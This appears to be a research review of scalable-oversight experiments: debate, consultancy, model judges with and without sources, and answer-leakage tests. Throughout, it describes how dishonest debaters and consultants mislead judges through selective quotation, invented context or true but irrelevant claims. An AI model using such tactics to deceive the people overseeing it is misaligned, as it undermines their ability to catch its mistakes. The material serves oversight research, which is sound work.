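In one study, 106 freelancers worked on 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimates. They had been told that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave a final estimate. Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

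The research questions did not help. People who had them answered 73% of the questions correctly, and people without them answered 74% correctly. GPT-4's answers were 75% correct, so participants would have done about as well by accepting all of them without doing any research.

Worse, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Many participants found nothing against the answer and took this as a sign that it was correct. One wrote that nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". That inference is reasonable if a search would normally turn up the objection, but a layperson may not know what to search for on a specialised point of law. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

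Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. But every participant saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research, so the experiment cannot show how much the answer influenced the search. People researching an unfamiliar legal question on their own might have settled on the same plausible mistake. A group that did its research before seeing the answer would help separate the two explanations. SAGE similarly writes its first query without using the answer it is judging.

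The experiment also sets a higher baseline for oversight, because a judge who always agrees with the model scores 75%, compared with 50% in the usual form of consultancy. Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether an oversight method does better than trusting the model.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. In it, people who chatted with a language model outperformed both the model and unaided people. On the general-knowledge questions, conversations that ended in a correct answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 human turns compared with 5.6. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. This would raise scores without anyone catching the model's mistakes, and it would stop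 working once the model knew everything its judges did. The evidence is indirect, because difficult questions would probably produce longer conversations anyway.

DeepMind's division of work scored 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for relying on the AI judge alone. It does better by finding cases where people are more reliable than the AI, and such cases may be much harder to find in surgery or law than in everyday factual questions.

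### What a model judge needs to see

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had models judge the same outputs with and without the source material. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a preprint from the company Hosho, they report that access to the source matters more than which model is the judge.

In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system replied that the passages it had retrieved did not include the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

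Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on 1,100 claims, with and without the source document. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The cheapest judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored far higher with the document than the most expensive, Claude Opus 4.8, did without it, even though Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much.

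Giving the judge a reference answer had very different effects on two kinds of task:

| What the judge saw besides the output | News summaries | Questions with one correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference answer | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference answer | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Both | 0.618 | 0.903 |

A single reference is enough to judge the answer to a question with one correct answer, but a news article can have many correct summaries. A judge that compares a summary with one reference may therefore reject a true sentence because the reference leaves it out. This happened even when the judge also had the article. It wrongly flagged 70% of the correct sentences, compared with 31% when it had only the article.

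The wrong source can be worse than no source. On answers that contained no errors, the judge made an average of 7.5 false complaints with the right source, 12.4 without a source, and 20.9 with a source from a different question. A judge with search therefore needs a way to detect when its evidence does not address the claim.

The packet can be small if it contains the right material. In Kumar and colleagues' test, a judge that saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it saw the whole source. It also made slightly more false complaints with the smaller packet. However, Kumar and colleagues already knew which source was the right one, while a judge that searches the web has to find it first.

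In one test, numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint reduced false complaints by about a seventh, and the judge still found almost as many errors. In another, asking the judge to restate a long source before judging lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, even though the restatements were mostly faithful. That drop is a reason to be cautious about designs like SAGE, whose judge reads summaries instead of the original passages.

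Kumar and colleagues also tested what happens when a system acts on the judge's complaints. They asked models to revise responses that had to follow instructions about format, length or wording. The responses met 84% of the requirements before revision, 70% after revision with feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, and 87% after revision without feedback. The judge's complaints had led the models to change things that were already correct.

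These results need independent confirmation. Of the 81 predictions that Kumar and colleagues tested, 32 met the targets they had set in advance, but outsiders cannot yet verify when they set those targets. For some results, another model decided whether a complaint matched a known error, and no person checked its decisions. The tests of restating, citations and shorter sources were each run only once. The main comparison, between judges with and without the document, is more reliable because the researchers scored it directly against human labels.

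### Whether model judges over-rely too

Kumar and colleagues never gave the model judge another AI's reasoning or verdict, so their study does not test whether models over-rely on these as people do. The closest evidence comes from the reference summaries. When the judge had both an article and a reference summary, it behaved more as it did with the reference alone than with the article alone. It may have relied on the text that was easier to compare, much as people in the 2023 experiment relied on an explanation even when they also had the passages. But the comparison is loose, because a reference summary is correct and the explanation at issue is a mistaken argument.

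Showing a judge evidence does not guarantee that the judge will use it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined judges that gave one-sided verdicts on claims with substantial evidence both for and against. In one test, the judge had to list the evidence on each side before ruling, and in most of these cases it still ruled against the opposing evidence it had listed. Two open-weight models did this less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. These judges had not seen another AI's verdict, so hiding the assistant's conclusion would not have fixed the problem.

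Labels can also sway model judges. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges rated the same responses more favorably when they were labeled as human-written, and when they were dated 2025 rather than 1950. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges rarely mentioned such cues in their explanations, even when the cues had changed their verdicts. A developer therefore cannot tell whether an assistant's verdict influenced a model judge just by reading the judge's explanation.

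People and models may also over-rely for different reasons. Some participants in the 2023 experiment said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. A model judge might follow a verdict because its training rewarded agreement, or ignore one because it strongly favored a different answer. Recchia and colleagues recommend that researchers consider confirmation bias in model judges, since earlier studies have found it in language models.

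Researchers could directly test how a verdict affects a model judge by giving it the same evidence packet with no verdict, a correct verdict and a wrong one, and measuring how often its decision changes. They could then add the reasoning behind each verdict. The results would matter for systems already in use, such as SAGE, whose judge reads the notes from its reflection steps and so has seen something close to a verdict before it gives its own.

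## Guiding debaters with retrieved material without giving away the answer

A judge with search can also use what it finds to steer the debate before the verdict. Suppose one debater argues that Erica Campbell sang the *Half & Half* theme and the other argues for Melonie Daniels. The judge notices that neither has mentioned the programme's credits. It could improve the debate by telling them to cite the credits, but revealing that the credits name Daniels would more or less end the debate.

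The table gives invented examples of six kinds of guidance, each in a version that leaves the question open and a version that gives the answer away.

| Guidance | Leaves the question open | Gives the answer away |
|---|---|---|
| Name a missing fact | "Neither of you has shown who recorded the vocals" | "We still need proof that Daniels recorded the vocals" |
| Ask both sides the same question | "What is your source for the singer's name?" | "Why do the best sources name Daniels?" |
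| Point to a source | "Cite the programme's credits" | "The credits name Daniels" |
| Supply the same passages to both | Everything the search found about the show's music | Only the pages that name Daniels |
| Require a reply to an objection | "Campbell's side must show a credit, and Daniels's side must show that she sang the song as well as co-writing it" | "Campbell's side must explain why no source names her" |
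| Give a marking scheme | "Official credits count for more than fan sites" | "Naming the song's co-writer earns extra marks" |

Objections are the hardest to keep neutral, because a specific objection normally counts against one side. The open version in the table therefore gives each debater an objection to answer.

Questions can also reveal what a judge thinks. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) sorts the remarks US Supreme Court justices make to advocates. Its categories include requests for missing facts and signals of support for the advocate's position. The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) could likewise influence debaters through their questions.

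Marking schemes are already common. The debaters in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) knew in advance that they would gain credit for verifiable facts and lose it for unsupported claims or misrepresented evidence. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) gives the most weight to decisive tests, meaning those that would reverse the result if an answer failed them.

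A scheme cannot give away the answer to a question its writers haven't seen. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) builds its guidelines from a small set of labelled examples, so the labels that shape them come from other cases. But a scheme does not supply missing evidence. Kumar and colleagues found that telling a judge what counts as an error reduced its false complaints but did not help it find more errors.

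A judge can also require debaters to search without telling them what to find. *MAD-Fact* (2025) compares optional search, where each agent decides whether to search before speaking, with mandatory search, which is partly meant to counter overconfidence.

### What goes wrong when guidance says too much

If the debaters learn that the credits name Daniels, Campbell's defender has to concede or argue around them, and Daniels's defender no longer needs to look for evidence. The judge may well reach the right verdict, but because of its own search rather than the debate. If the rules let debaters change their answers, those trained to win also have a reason to argue for whatever they think the judge believes.

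Guidance can give the judge the answer. This matters most when one model searches and another gives the verdict. In *Tool-MAD*, the judge receives the debate and a score for how factually consistent and relevant each debater's arguments are. A judge could ignore the arguments and side with the higher score, and its accuracy might still rise. The judge agent in *SAMVAD* (2025), a simulation of an Indian court, gives safer help. It retrieves the relevant legal principles and standard of proof, then writes impartial instructions for the adjudicators who decide the case.

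Mistaken guidance can push both debaters towards the same error. Suppose the judge finds a page that wrongly names Campbell and passes it to both sides. If the debater defending Daniels gives in, the debaters' agreement looks like confirmation, although it comes from a single page.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes a panel that is vulnerable to this problem. Three GPT-5.5 agents with different roles, one of them a sceptic, read the same claim and evidence, and each may revise its verdict after reading the others' arguments. A fixed rule then checks for a majority before applying the sceptic's veto, so if a misleading passage convinces the other two agents that the evidence supports the claim, the sceptic cannot block that verdict.

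Shared errors are common even when retrieval helps. In *Learning to Break* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2023), two copies of a model answered questions, read each other's answers and revised their own. With Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, both copies ended on the same wrong answer for about 44% of HotpotQA questions. This fell to about 35% when they could draw on a shared pool of Google and Wikipedia results. (Both percentages are the paper's overall agreement rate minus its rate of agreement on a correct answer.) The experiment did not trace how many of the remaining errors came from bad passages.

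Wang and colleagues also warn that giving every debater the same passages can hinder their arguments. They got better results when each debater chose up to three passages from the pool before speaking.

### A test for answer leakage

To measure leakage, a researcher can show a reader the question, both answers and the guidance, but none of the debate, and ask which answer the evaluator favours. The reader should be able to tell from guidance such as "The credits name Daniels", but not from "Cite the programme's credits".

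Suppose a reader sees 200 pieces of guidance, half from an evaluator that favours the first answer and half from one that favours the second, and guesses which answer the evaluator favours in each case. Suppose the reader is right 130 times, or 65%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Random guessing would produce a score this high less than once in 10,000 attempts.

Information theory can express the leak in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely answers. If the reader is right with probability *p* whichever answer the evaluator favours, the guess carries this many bits:

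1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.65, this is 1 − 0.404 − 0.530 = 0.066, or about 0.07 bits. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 200 guesses. The 95% interval for the reader's accuracy is about 58% to 72%, which corresponds to 0.02 to 0.14 bits.

A small average can also hide serious leaks. If 60 of 200 pieces of guidance gave the answer away completely and the other 140 revealed nothing, the reader would guess about 130 answers correctly, including about 70 by luck. The guidance would carry an average of 0.3 bits, but 60 of the debates would be useless as tests of debate. Asking readers how confident they are in each guess would help distinguish guidance that gives the answer away from guidance that reveals nothing.

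The test needs a control in which readers see only the question and answers, because some will already know who sang the song. If readers score 60% without the guidance and 65% with it, the guidance has added only five points. Researchers should also score guesses against the answer the evaluator favours, and check separately whether that answer is correct. Otherwise, guidance that pushes everyone towards Campbell could appear harmless because readers who follow it get the question wrong.

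Related measures developed for hints to people answering questions fit a debate less well. *WikiHint* (2024) measures how similar each word of a hint is in meaning to the answer. If the choice is between Campbell and Daniels, this could miss "the credits do not list Campbell", which settles the choice without mentioning Daniels, and could flag the harmless "do the credits name Campbell or Daniels?" *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) asks a language model that has the answer whether the hints reveal too much, but such a model may misjudge what somebody without the answer would infer. *HintEval* (2025) separates leakage from convergence, which is how far a hint narrows the possible answers. With only two answers, this distinction nearly disappears, because ruling one out reveals the other.

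The closest precedent for the guessing test is *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, in which Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write hints that help a larger model answer multiple-choice questions about images. The hints steer the larger model away from a likely mistake, for example by asking it to distinguish between two plausible alternatives. To make the training examples, one model that had the correct answer proposed hints, and another edited out anything that gave the answer away. The researchers kept hints that corrected a wrong answer or left a right one unchanged.

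To check whether the hints leaked the answer, Hou and colleagues trained small text models to pick the correct option without the image, both with and without the hint. The models with the hint were never significantly more accurate than those given only the options, or than the 25% expected by chance. A manual check of 100 hints also found none that disclosed the answer. This is good evidence against obvious leaks, though a more capable reader might have noticed subtler ones. A researcher testing guidance for debaters should use a reader at least as capable as the debaters and the judge.

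The hints still raised accuracy by 3.8 to 7.7 percentage points on the three models that Hou and colleagues used in training. They calculate the change as (1 − *B*)*R* − *BH*, where *B* is accuracy without hints, *R* is the share of wrong answers that hints correct, and *H* is the share of right answers that hints make wrong. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, this gives 0.2175 × 0.494 − 0.7825 × 0.060, or about six points. The same calculation would work for verdicts in guided debates, and reporting *H* separately would show how much damage mistaken guidance does.

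These results suggest that guidance can help without giving away the answer when it points to evidence the recipient can inspect. Hou and colleagues' hints help a model that can see the image, just as "cite the credits" helps a debater who can look them up.

### When a passage settles the question

TV Guide's reply would fail the leakage test because anyone who reads it can pick Daniels, and rewording it will not help unless it removes her name. Any passage that settles the question by itself leaks the answer, because a reader who sees it can guess correctly without the debate.

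A retrieved passage that points toward the answer can still be proper evidence. Guidance gives away the verdict only when it reveals the evaluator's own conclusion in addition to what the passages show. Raters in the DeepMind study did better with quotations than with reasoning and verdicts, which is one reason to keep the passages separate from the evaluator's conclusions.

A researcher can separate the effect of the passages from that of the evaluator's directions by running the test in stages. Suppose readers score 50% with only the question and answers, 80% when they also see the passages, and 90% when they also see the directions. The passages account for the first 30 points, and the directions reveal enough to add another 10.

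The choice of passages can disclose a verdict too. An evaluator that has settled on Daniels might send debaters only the pages that name her, and those pages would count as legitimate evidence under the staged test. One safeguard is to select passages using the question alone, as Badshah and colleagues do for SAGE's first query. Another is to have the directions written by a model that has not seen the evaluator's conclusion. A researcher could also check whether the evaluator sends the same directions when told to assume the other answer is correct.

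### Whether a judge with search still needs a debate

A judge who can find the answer may not need a debate, and in the theme song example the judge doesn't. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 finding that debate did no better than giving the judge the article also supports this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate experiments have often studied judges who lack decisive evidence, and that gains over consultancy were smaller when researchers moved to mathematics, coding and logic.

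But searches often return evidence that does not settle the question, and incomplete or conflicting evidence caused some of SAGE's errors. Suppose the judge had found only a page that lists Daniels as a co-writer and a fan site that names Campbell as the singer. The debaters could usefully argue about whether a writing credit is evidence of who sang, and where the fan site got its information.

More often, SAGE's judge had accurate evidence and misused it. A debater defending the other answer might have pointed out the mistake, so debate could help even when the judge already has the right passage.

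*Debating Truth* (2025) gives some support for this. In its system, two debaters take opposing positions on a claim and argue from evidence, and a moderator gives the verdict. The system outperformed single-agent and multi-agent alternatives on the AVeriTeC benchmark with evidence of varying quality. The researchers attribute this to debaters catching evidence that other methods misinterpret or overlook. However, they also trained the moderator on synthetic debates, so the debate may account for only part of the improvement.

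On Wang and colleagues' medical questions, a single Qwen model's accuracy fell from 65.9% to 52.4% when it received all the retrieved passages. Two debaters who chose their own passages reached 70.9%, compared with 67.1% for a debate without retrieval. Much of the advantage over the single model may come from the debaters' ability to ignore bad passages. The gain over debate without retrieval is about four points on 595 questions, which could be partly due to chance.

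The objection is still useful because it suggests the right baseline for a guided debate, which is the same judge reading the same passages without a debate. If the guided debate does no better, the developer can save the cost of running the debaters.

### The closest experiments

Several systems combine retrieval with debate, but none of their experiments isolates the effect of guidance from the judge.

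Some research uses retrieval to help debaters argue their side. *ConQRet* (Dhole, Shu and Agichtein, 2025) defines retrieval-augmented argumentation as retrieving evidence for one side of a controversial question and writing an argument from it. *R-Debater* (2025) applies a similar idea to debates with several turns, retrieving earlier arguments and adapting them to new debates. No judge directs the search in either design.

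The benchmark that Dhole and colleagues built from the debate site ProCon.org has 98 topics and about 6,500 web documents. They tested how well a search could find the sources that ProCon cites for each side. These are the shares of the top ten results that were sources for the intended side:

| Search method | Pro side | Con side |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 18.6% | 24.5% |
| Reranked by a language model with general instructions | 24.8% | 29.3% |
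| Reranked with instructions to favour that side | 33.1% | 28.6% |

Asking for one side's evidence helped the pro side but not the con side. An evaluator that searches separately for each debater could therefore end up giving them evidence of unequal quality. On a factual question, the imbalance might also leak the answer, since there may be no reliable source for the wrong answer.

Other systems let a judge decide whether to keep searching. In *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination* (2025), one agent argues that the retrieved material is sufficient, another argues that it is not and proposes a new query, and a judge picks the winner. In a second debate, one agent answers from the documents and the other from its own knowledge. *TRIO* (2026) uses almost the same first debate to generate training data. A ruling that the evidence is insufficient need not reveal an answer, but the new query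 might. For example, searching for "Melonie Daniels *Half & Half*" instead of "*Half & Half* theme song credits" would suggest an answer.

To steer a debate this way, a judge has to recognise when evidence is missing, and general-purpose models may accept too little. In an experiment without debaters, *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) compared a judge trained to score the sufficiency of evidence with two general-purpose models on 101 scientific claims. The general-purpose models gave higher sufficiency scores on average. The trained judge kept the search going longest, averaging 3.21 assessments per claim, and agreed most often with the reference labels, at 80%.

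The nearest match is the system in *LabourCrew* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026), which answers questions about Bangladesh's labour law. One agent argues for the worker and another for the employer. Both must cite passages from a shared ledger and cannot search for themselves. An auditor then checks their claims for contradictions and missing provisions. If it finds a gap, it can request more retrieval, specifying where to start and which links in the statute to follow. The new passages go into the ledger, and the two sides argue again.

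Faria and colleagues compared this arrangement with an otherwise identical one in which the advocates could search for themselves. Restricting them to the ledger cut unsupported claims from 6.4% to 1.2% and raised a measure of faithfulness to the evidence from 0.77 to 0.82. Part of the drop may follow directly from the rule, since the advocates could no longer cite anything outside the ledger. Both versions included the auditor's requests, so the comparison tests who controls the evidence.

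Those requests were also rare. The average number of rounds for each type of question implies only about 25 extra rounds across all 500 questions, mostly on hypothetical questions and those that required several provisions. Faria and colleagues report that revising queries in light of what the arguments lacked made retrieval more precise. That is encouraging, but it does not show that the revisions made the final answers correct more often. Their system also has no judge to choose between the two sides. A neutral agent states the governing rule without declaring a winner, and another agent writes the opinion.

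To test the judge's guidance, researchers would keep the debaters, the judge and the initial passages the same and vary only the directions. Some debates would have no directions, and others would have neutral or deliberately mistaken ones. The directions would go to the debaters, the judge or both. Another group of judges would read the passages without any debate. Before the researchers compared the verdicts with reference answers, readers who saw no debate would check whether each set of directions gave away the answer.

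## Letting the judge check debaters' claims against sources

A judge can use sources to check what debaters have said after they argue. Most experiments have let judges check only whether a quotation appears in a text, which seems to help a good deal. There is less evidence on broader checks, and in one small experiment a judge that could verify a few claims made more mistakes than a judge that could verify none.

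### Debates about a story the judge has not read

The best-known experiments use QuALITY, a public set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Researchers usually choose old science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words, which judges are unlikely to know. They keep questions that readers with unlimited time answered correctly and most readers with 45 seconds got wrong. In each debate, one side argues for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. As in the design Bowman described, only the debaters read the story, and the judge relies on their arguments and quotations.

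*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. A turn could contain 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software highlighted as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the final probability given to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The logarithm rewards judges for reporting what they really believe. The penalty for continuing stops them from prolonging the debate until they have seen most of the story. In practice, debaters revealed only 3.5% of it on average.

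Judges chose correctly in 84% of these debates, compared with 74% of consultancies. Their scores averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. A judge who gave each answer a 50% probability and stopped at once would have scored −1, which is better than the consultancy average. Judges of consultancies took more rounds and were often confident in wrong answers.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters and tested both human and model judges. In their main experiments, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one that a second model rated most persuasive. These are the accuracies from the two studies:

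| Judges and debaters | No story or arguments | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges, human debaters (2023) | not tested | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| Human judges, GPT-4 debaters (2023) | not tested | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| Human judges, GPT-4-Turbo debaters (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| Model judge, GPT-4-Turbo debaters (2024) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

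For the model judge, debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing and reading the story. The estimates for human judges are less certain because they come from other readers' results and debaters' opinions of how clear the questions were.

Debate showed no advantage with GPT-4 debaters in 2023, partly because GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. When it acted as a consultant for the wrong answer, judges still chose correctly 87% of the time, compared with 60% for human consultants. GPT-4 also repeated itself in debates, where about a third of the material it quoted had already appeared.

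Kenton and colleagues extended the design in 2024 to questions about Wikipedia articles and to graduate-level science questions with an expert's explanation as the hidden text. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges. Debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, but all four did best when they read the text directly.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a consultant that could choose which answer to defend. It chose the correct answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, and judges were more accurate with this consultant than with a debate in which one debater chose its side. But judges were much worse at noticing when the consultant had chosen wrongly. A developer who expects a model to be right most of the time may therefore get more accurate verdicts on average by using a consultant instead of a debate, but will miss more of the model's mistakes.

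### What a quotation check can catch

Khan and colleagues use a simple program to check debaters' quotations against the story. Debaters put marks around anything they quote, and the program searches the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labels each quotation verified or unverified, and Khan and colleagues instruct the judge to trust only verified quotations.

Small details in how quotes are requested and checked matter. In a research update on debate, Anthropic (2023) used a stricter match that labelled a quotation unverified if the debater made even a harmless copying error, so an honest debater could lose good evidence. Kenton and colleagues asked debaters for a "passage" instead of a "quote", because models asked for quotes tended to copy only what characters said aloud.

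Khan and colleagues found that a model judge was least accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, more accurate when they could do both, and most accurate when they could only quote. Arguments gave the debater defending the wrong answer more opportunity to mislead the judge. This fits the DeepMind finding that quotations helped people more safely than an assistant's reasoning did. Human judges also seem to have relied on quotations, since 81% of survey respondents said they mostly used them to decide.

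Kenton and colleagues conclude that if most of the benefit comes from verified quotations, the experiments provide little evidence that debaters' criticism of each other helps. They also doubt that people overseeing a far more capable system would have such a reliable check. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without such a check, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to find out.

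### What a genuine quotation leaves open

Suppose a page contains the sentence "Many fans think Erica Campbell sang the theme, but the credits name Melonie Daniels." A debater could quote "Erica Campbell sang the theme", and the program would verify it, although the rest of the sentence contradicts it. Because the program ignores punctuation, it would also verify those words if they came from a question.

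Debate is supposed to solve the problem of selective quotation, because the opponent can quote the rest of the sentence. Consultancy has no opponent to do this. Khan and colleagues read all the sessions in which human judges chose wrongly. In 74% of the consultancies among them, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. These consultants quoted passages that seemed to support them and left out the ones that did not. A judge who saw no contrary evidence could not tell whether the story contained none or the consultant had left it out.

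Opponents did not always supply the missing passage, either. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had chosen quotations poorly, often leaving out a sentence from the story that would have settled the question. In 26% of them, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. An answer may depend, for instance, on the tone of a whole scene or on something that never happens. A debate could have both faults.

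Genuine quotations can also be irrelevant. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes part of a debate about why a family in a story is travelling together. One debater argues that they hope to make money and quotes the grandfather saying that he made a hundred million dollars. The quotation shows that he is rich but does not explain the journey, a problem that string matching could not detect.

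Judges with search also have to deal with web pages that are wrong, a difficulty these experiments avoid. In the experiments, the story is the final authority on what happens in it, so an accurate quotation is always good evidence about the story. A program would confirm that a quotation matches the ranking that misspells Daniels's first name, but the judge would still have to decide whether to believe the page.

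### Asking the debaters

A judge who suspects that a quotation is selective can ask for the rest of the passage. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, and letting a model ask questions during the debate lowered the accuracy of model judges. These results may seem surprising, since the judge knows best what it is unsure about.

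Letting judges question debaters may add little, because the debaters choose what to reveal in their answers. In the 2023 study, judges often struggled to get new quotations from GPT-4 even when they asked for them. Questions may be more useful when there is no opponent. Khan and colleagues found that model judges in consultancy became more accurate over several rounds of questioning, as they grew less inclined to agree with the consultant.

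Some human judges also ended debates too soon. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong in 2023, they had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so the debaters had no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning. The researchers suggest requiring one more round in both cases.

### What later training changed

The studies above mostly prompted existing models to debate. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 2 to win debates and trained the judge alongside it, using questions with known answers. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the questions and answers stayed at about 67% despite the same kind of training, so the improvement did not come from learning to guess.

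Arnesen and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3 8B to debate each other, rewarding arguments that raised the judge's confidence. They kept the judge fixed, and its accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training consultants to persuade the same judge did not produce a similar improvement.

They also introduced a stronger baseline called double consultancy, in which the judge reads one consultant's case for each answer and neither consultant sees the other's. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so much of debate's benefit on these questions seems to come from the judge seeing evidence for both answers, and less from rebuttal. Similarly, Khan et al. and Kenton et al. found that extra rounds did not make model judges more accurate.

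### A few yes-or-no checks made a judge worse

Checking a debater's claims independently should avoid the weakness of asking the debaters themselves. In April 2026, a researcher posted a small test of this idea on an online forum. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three invented worlds and 106 questions that required combining several facts. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened the economy of a state called the Ossene Compact relative to its rival's. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one.

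Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could read the description, debated each question for three rounds. The researcher ran every debate three times, producing 318 transcripts. A judge then read each transcript but not the description. Before deciding, it could check a limited number of claims with an "oracle", another copy of Llama 3.3 70B with the description. The oracle could answer "yes" if the description supported the claim, "no" if it contradicted the claim, or "not addressed".

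The table shows how often the judge sided with the dishonest debater.

| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates only) | not tested |

The researcher read the debates that a judge got right with no checks and wrong with some, and found two main causes.

About 60% of the 70B judge's new mistakes came from the oracle giving a false "no" that counted against the honest debater. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but no dispute. The oracle should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", which gave the judge what looked like independent proof that the honest debater was wrong.

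In about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes, the judge confirmed a claim from the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant. In the blockade debate, for example, a judge might confirm that the rival state kept control of the mountain passes. That could be true even if the blockade had harmed the rival far more than the Compact. A judge that counts confirmed claims without considering whether they are relevant to the question will reward a debater for making statements that are easy to confirm.

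The rise from 1.9% to 8.8% is an increase from six wrong verdicts to 28, which is unlikely to be chance. The smaller judge's rise from 18.6% to 21.4% could easily be chance. The zero error rate with 20 checks is also weak evidence, because a judge that was wrong 1.9% of the time would make no mistakes in nearly half of all samples of 39 debates.

The models were old by 2026, and the 70B judge had very little room to improve because it was right 98% of the time without any facts to check against. This was probably because Llama argued poorly for wrong answers. In the sample debate on the blockade, the dishonest debater conceded one of the main points against its own side, that the Compact's iron output had overtaken its earlier bronze output. More skilled dishonest debaters would leave more mistakes for checks to correct, but they might also be better at choosing true but irrelevant claims.

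### When checking helps

The calculation that Hou and colleagues used for hints also shows how a check that is usually right can do harm. Let *e* be the share of verdicts that are wrong without checks, *r* the share of those that checking corrects, and *f* the share of correct verdicts that it overturns. Then:

change in accuracy = *e·r* − (1 − *e*)·*f*

A judge with an error rate of *e* = 0.02, close to the 70B judge's, gets 20 of 1,000 debates wrong and 980 right. If checking corrects half of the wrong verdicts (*r* = 0.5) and overturns 5% of the right ones (*f* = 0.05), it fixes 10 verdicts but spoils 49, so accuracy falls from 98% to 94.1%. To break even, *r* would have to be 49 times as large as *f*. Even a check that corrected every mistake would lower accuracy if it overturned more than about 2% of the correct verdicts.

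The same check would help a weaker judge. With *e* = 0.24, the error rate of Khan and colleagues' model judge, it would correct 120 wrong verdicts in every 1,000 and make 38 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy by 8.2 percentage points.

The formula also gives a range for *f* in the forum experiment. With one check, the 70B judge's wrong verdicts rose from 6 to 28. If checking corrected none of the original six, it overturned 22 of the 312 correct verdicts, and if it corrected all six, it overturned 28. So *f* was between 7% and 9%, several times the rate above which checking adds more errors than it removes.

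The same tool can help one judge and harm another, so researchers should measure *r* and *f* on the cases where the judge will use it. A judge that checks only when unsure starts with a higher error rate on those cases, so it has more mistakes to correct.

Some changes to the check might lower *f*, although the experiment did not test them. The question about the Directorate contained two claims, that the Directorate paid and that nobody disputed the payment. Splitting them, as fact-checking systems split long answers, would have let the oracle confirm the payment and report that the text did not address whether anyone disputed it. The oracle could also return the sentence behind its answer, so that the judge could see when a "no" meant only that the text did not address the claim. To guard against irrelevant confirmations, the judge could write down before each check how a "yes" or a "no"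 would affect its verdict, and skip the check if neither would.

### Judges that stop checking when a critic speaks

In the forum experiment, the judge checked claims and drew the wrong conclusions. A judge may also stop checking because another model appears to have done it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the May 2026 study, found signs of this on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of logic puzzles about patterns in grids. The judge could see the whole task and nobody retrieved anything, so the study is direct evidence about checking arguments but only indirect evidence about checking sources.

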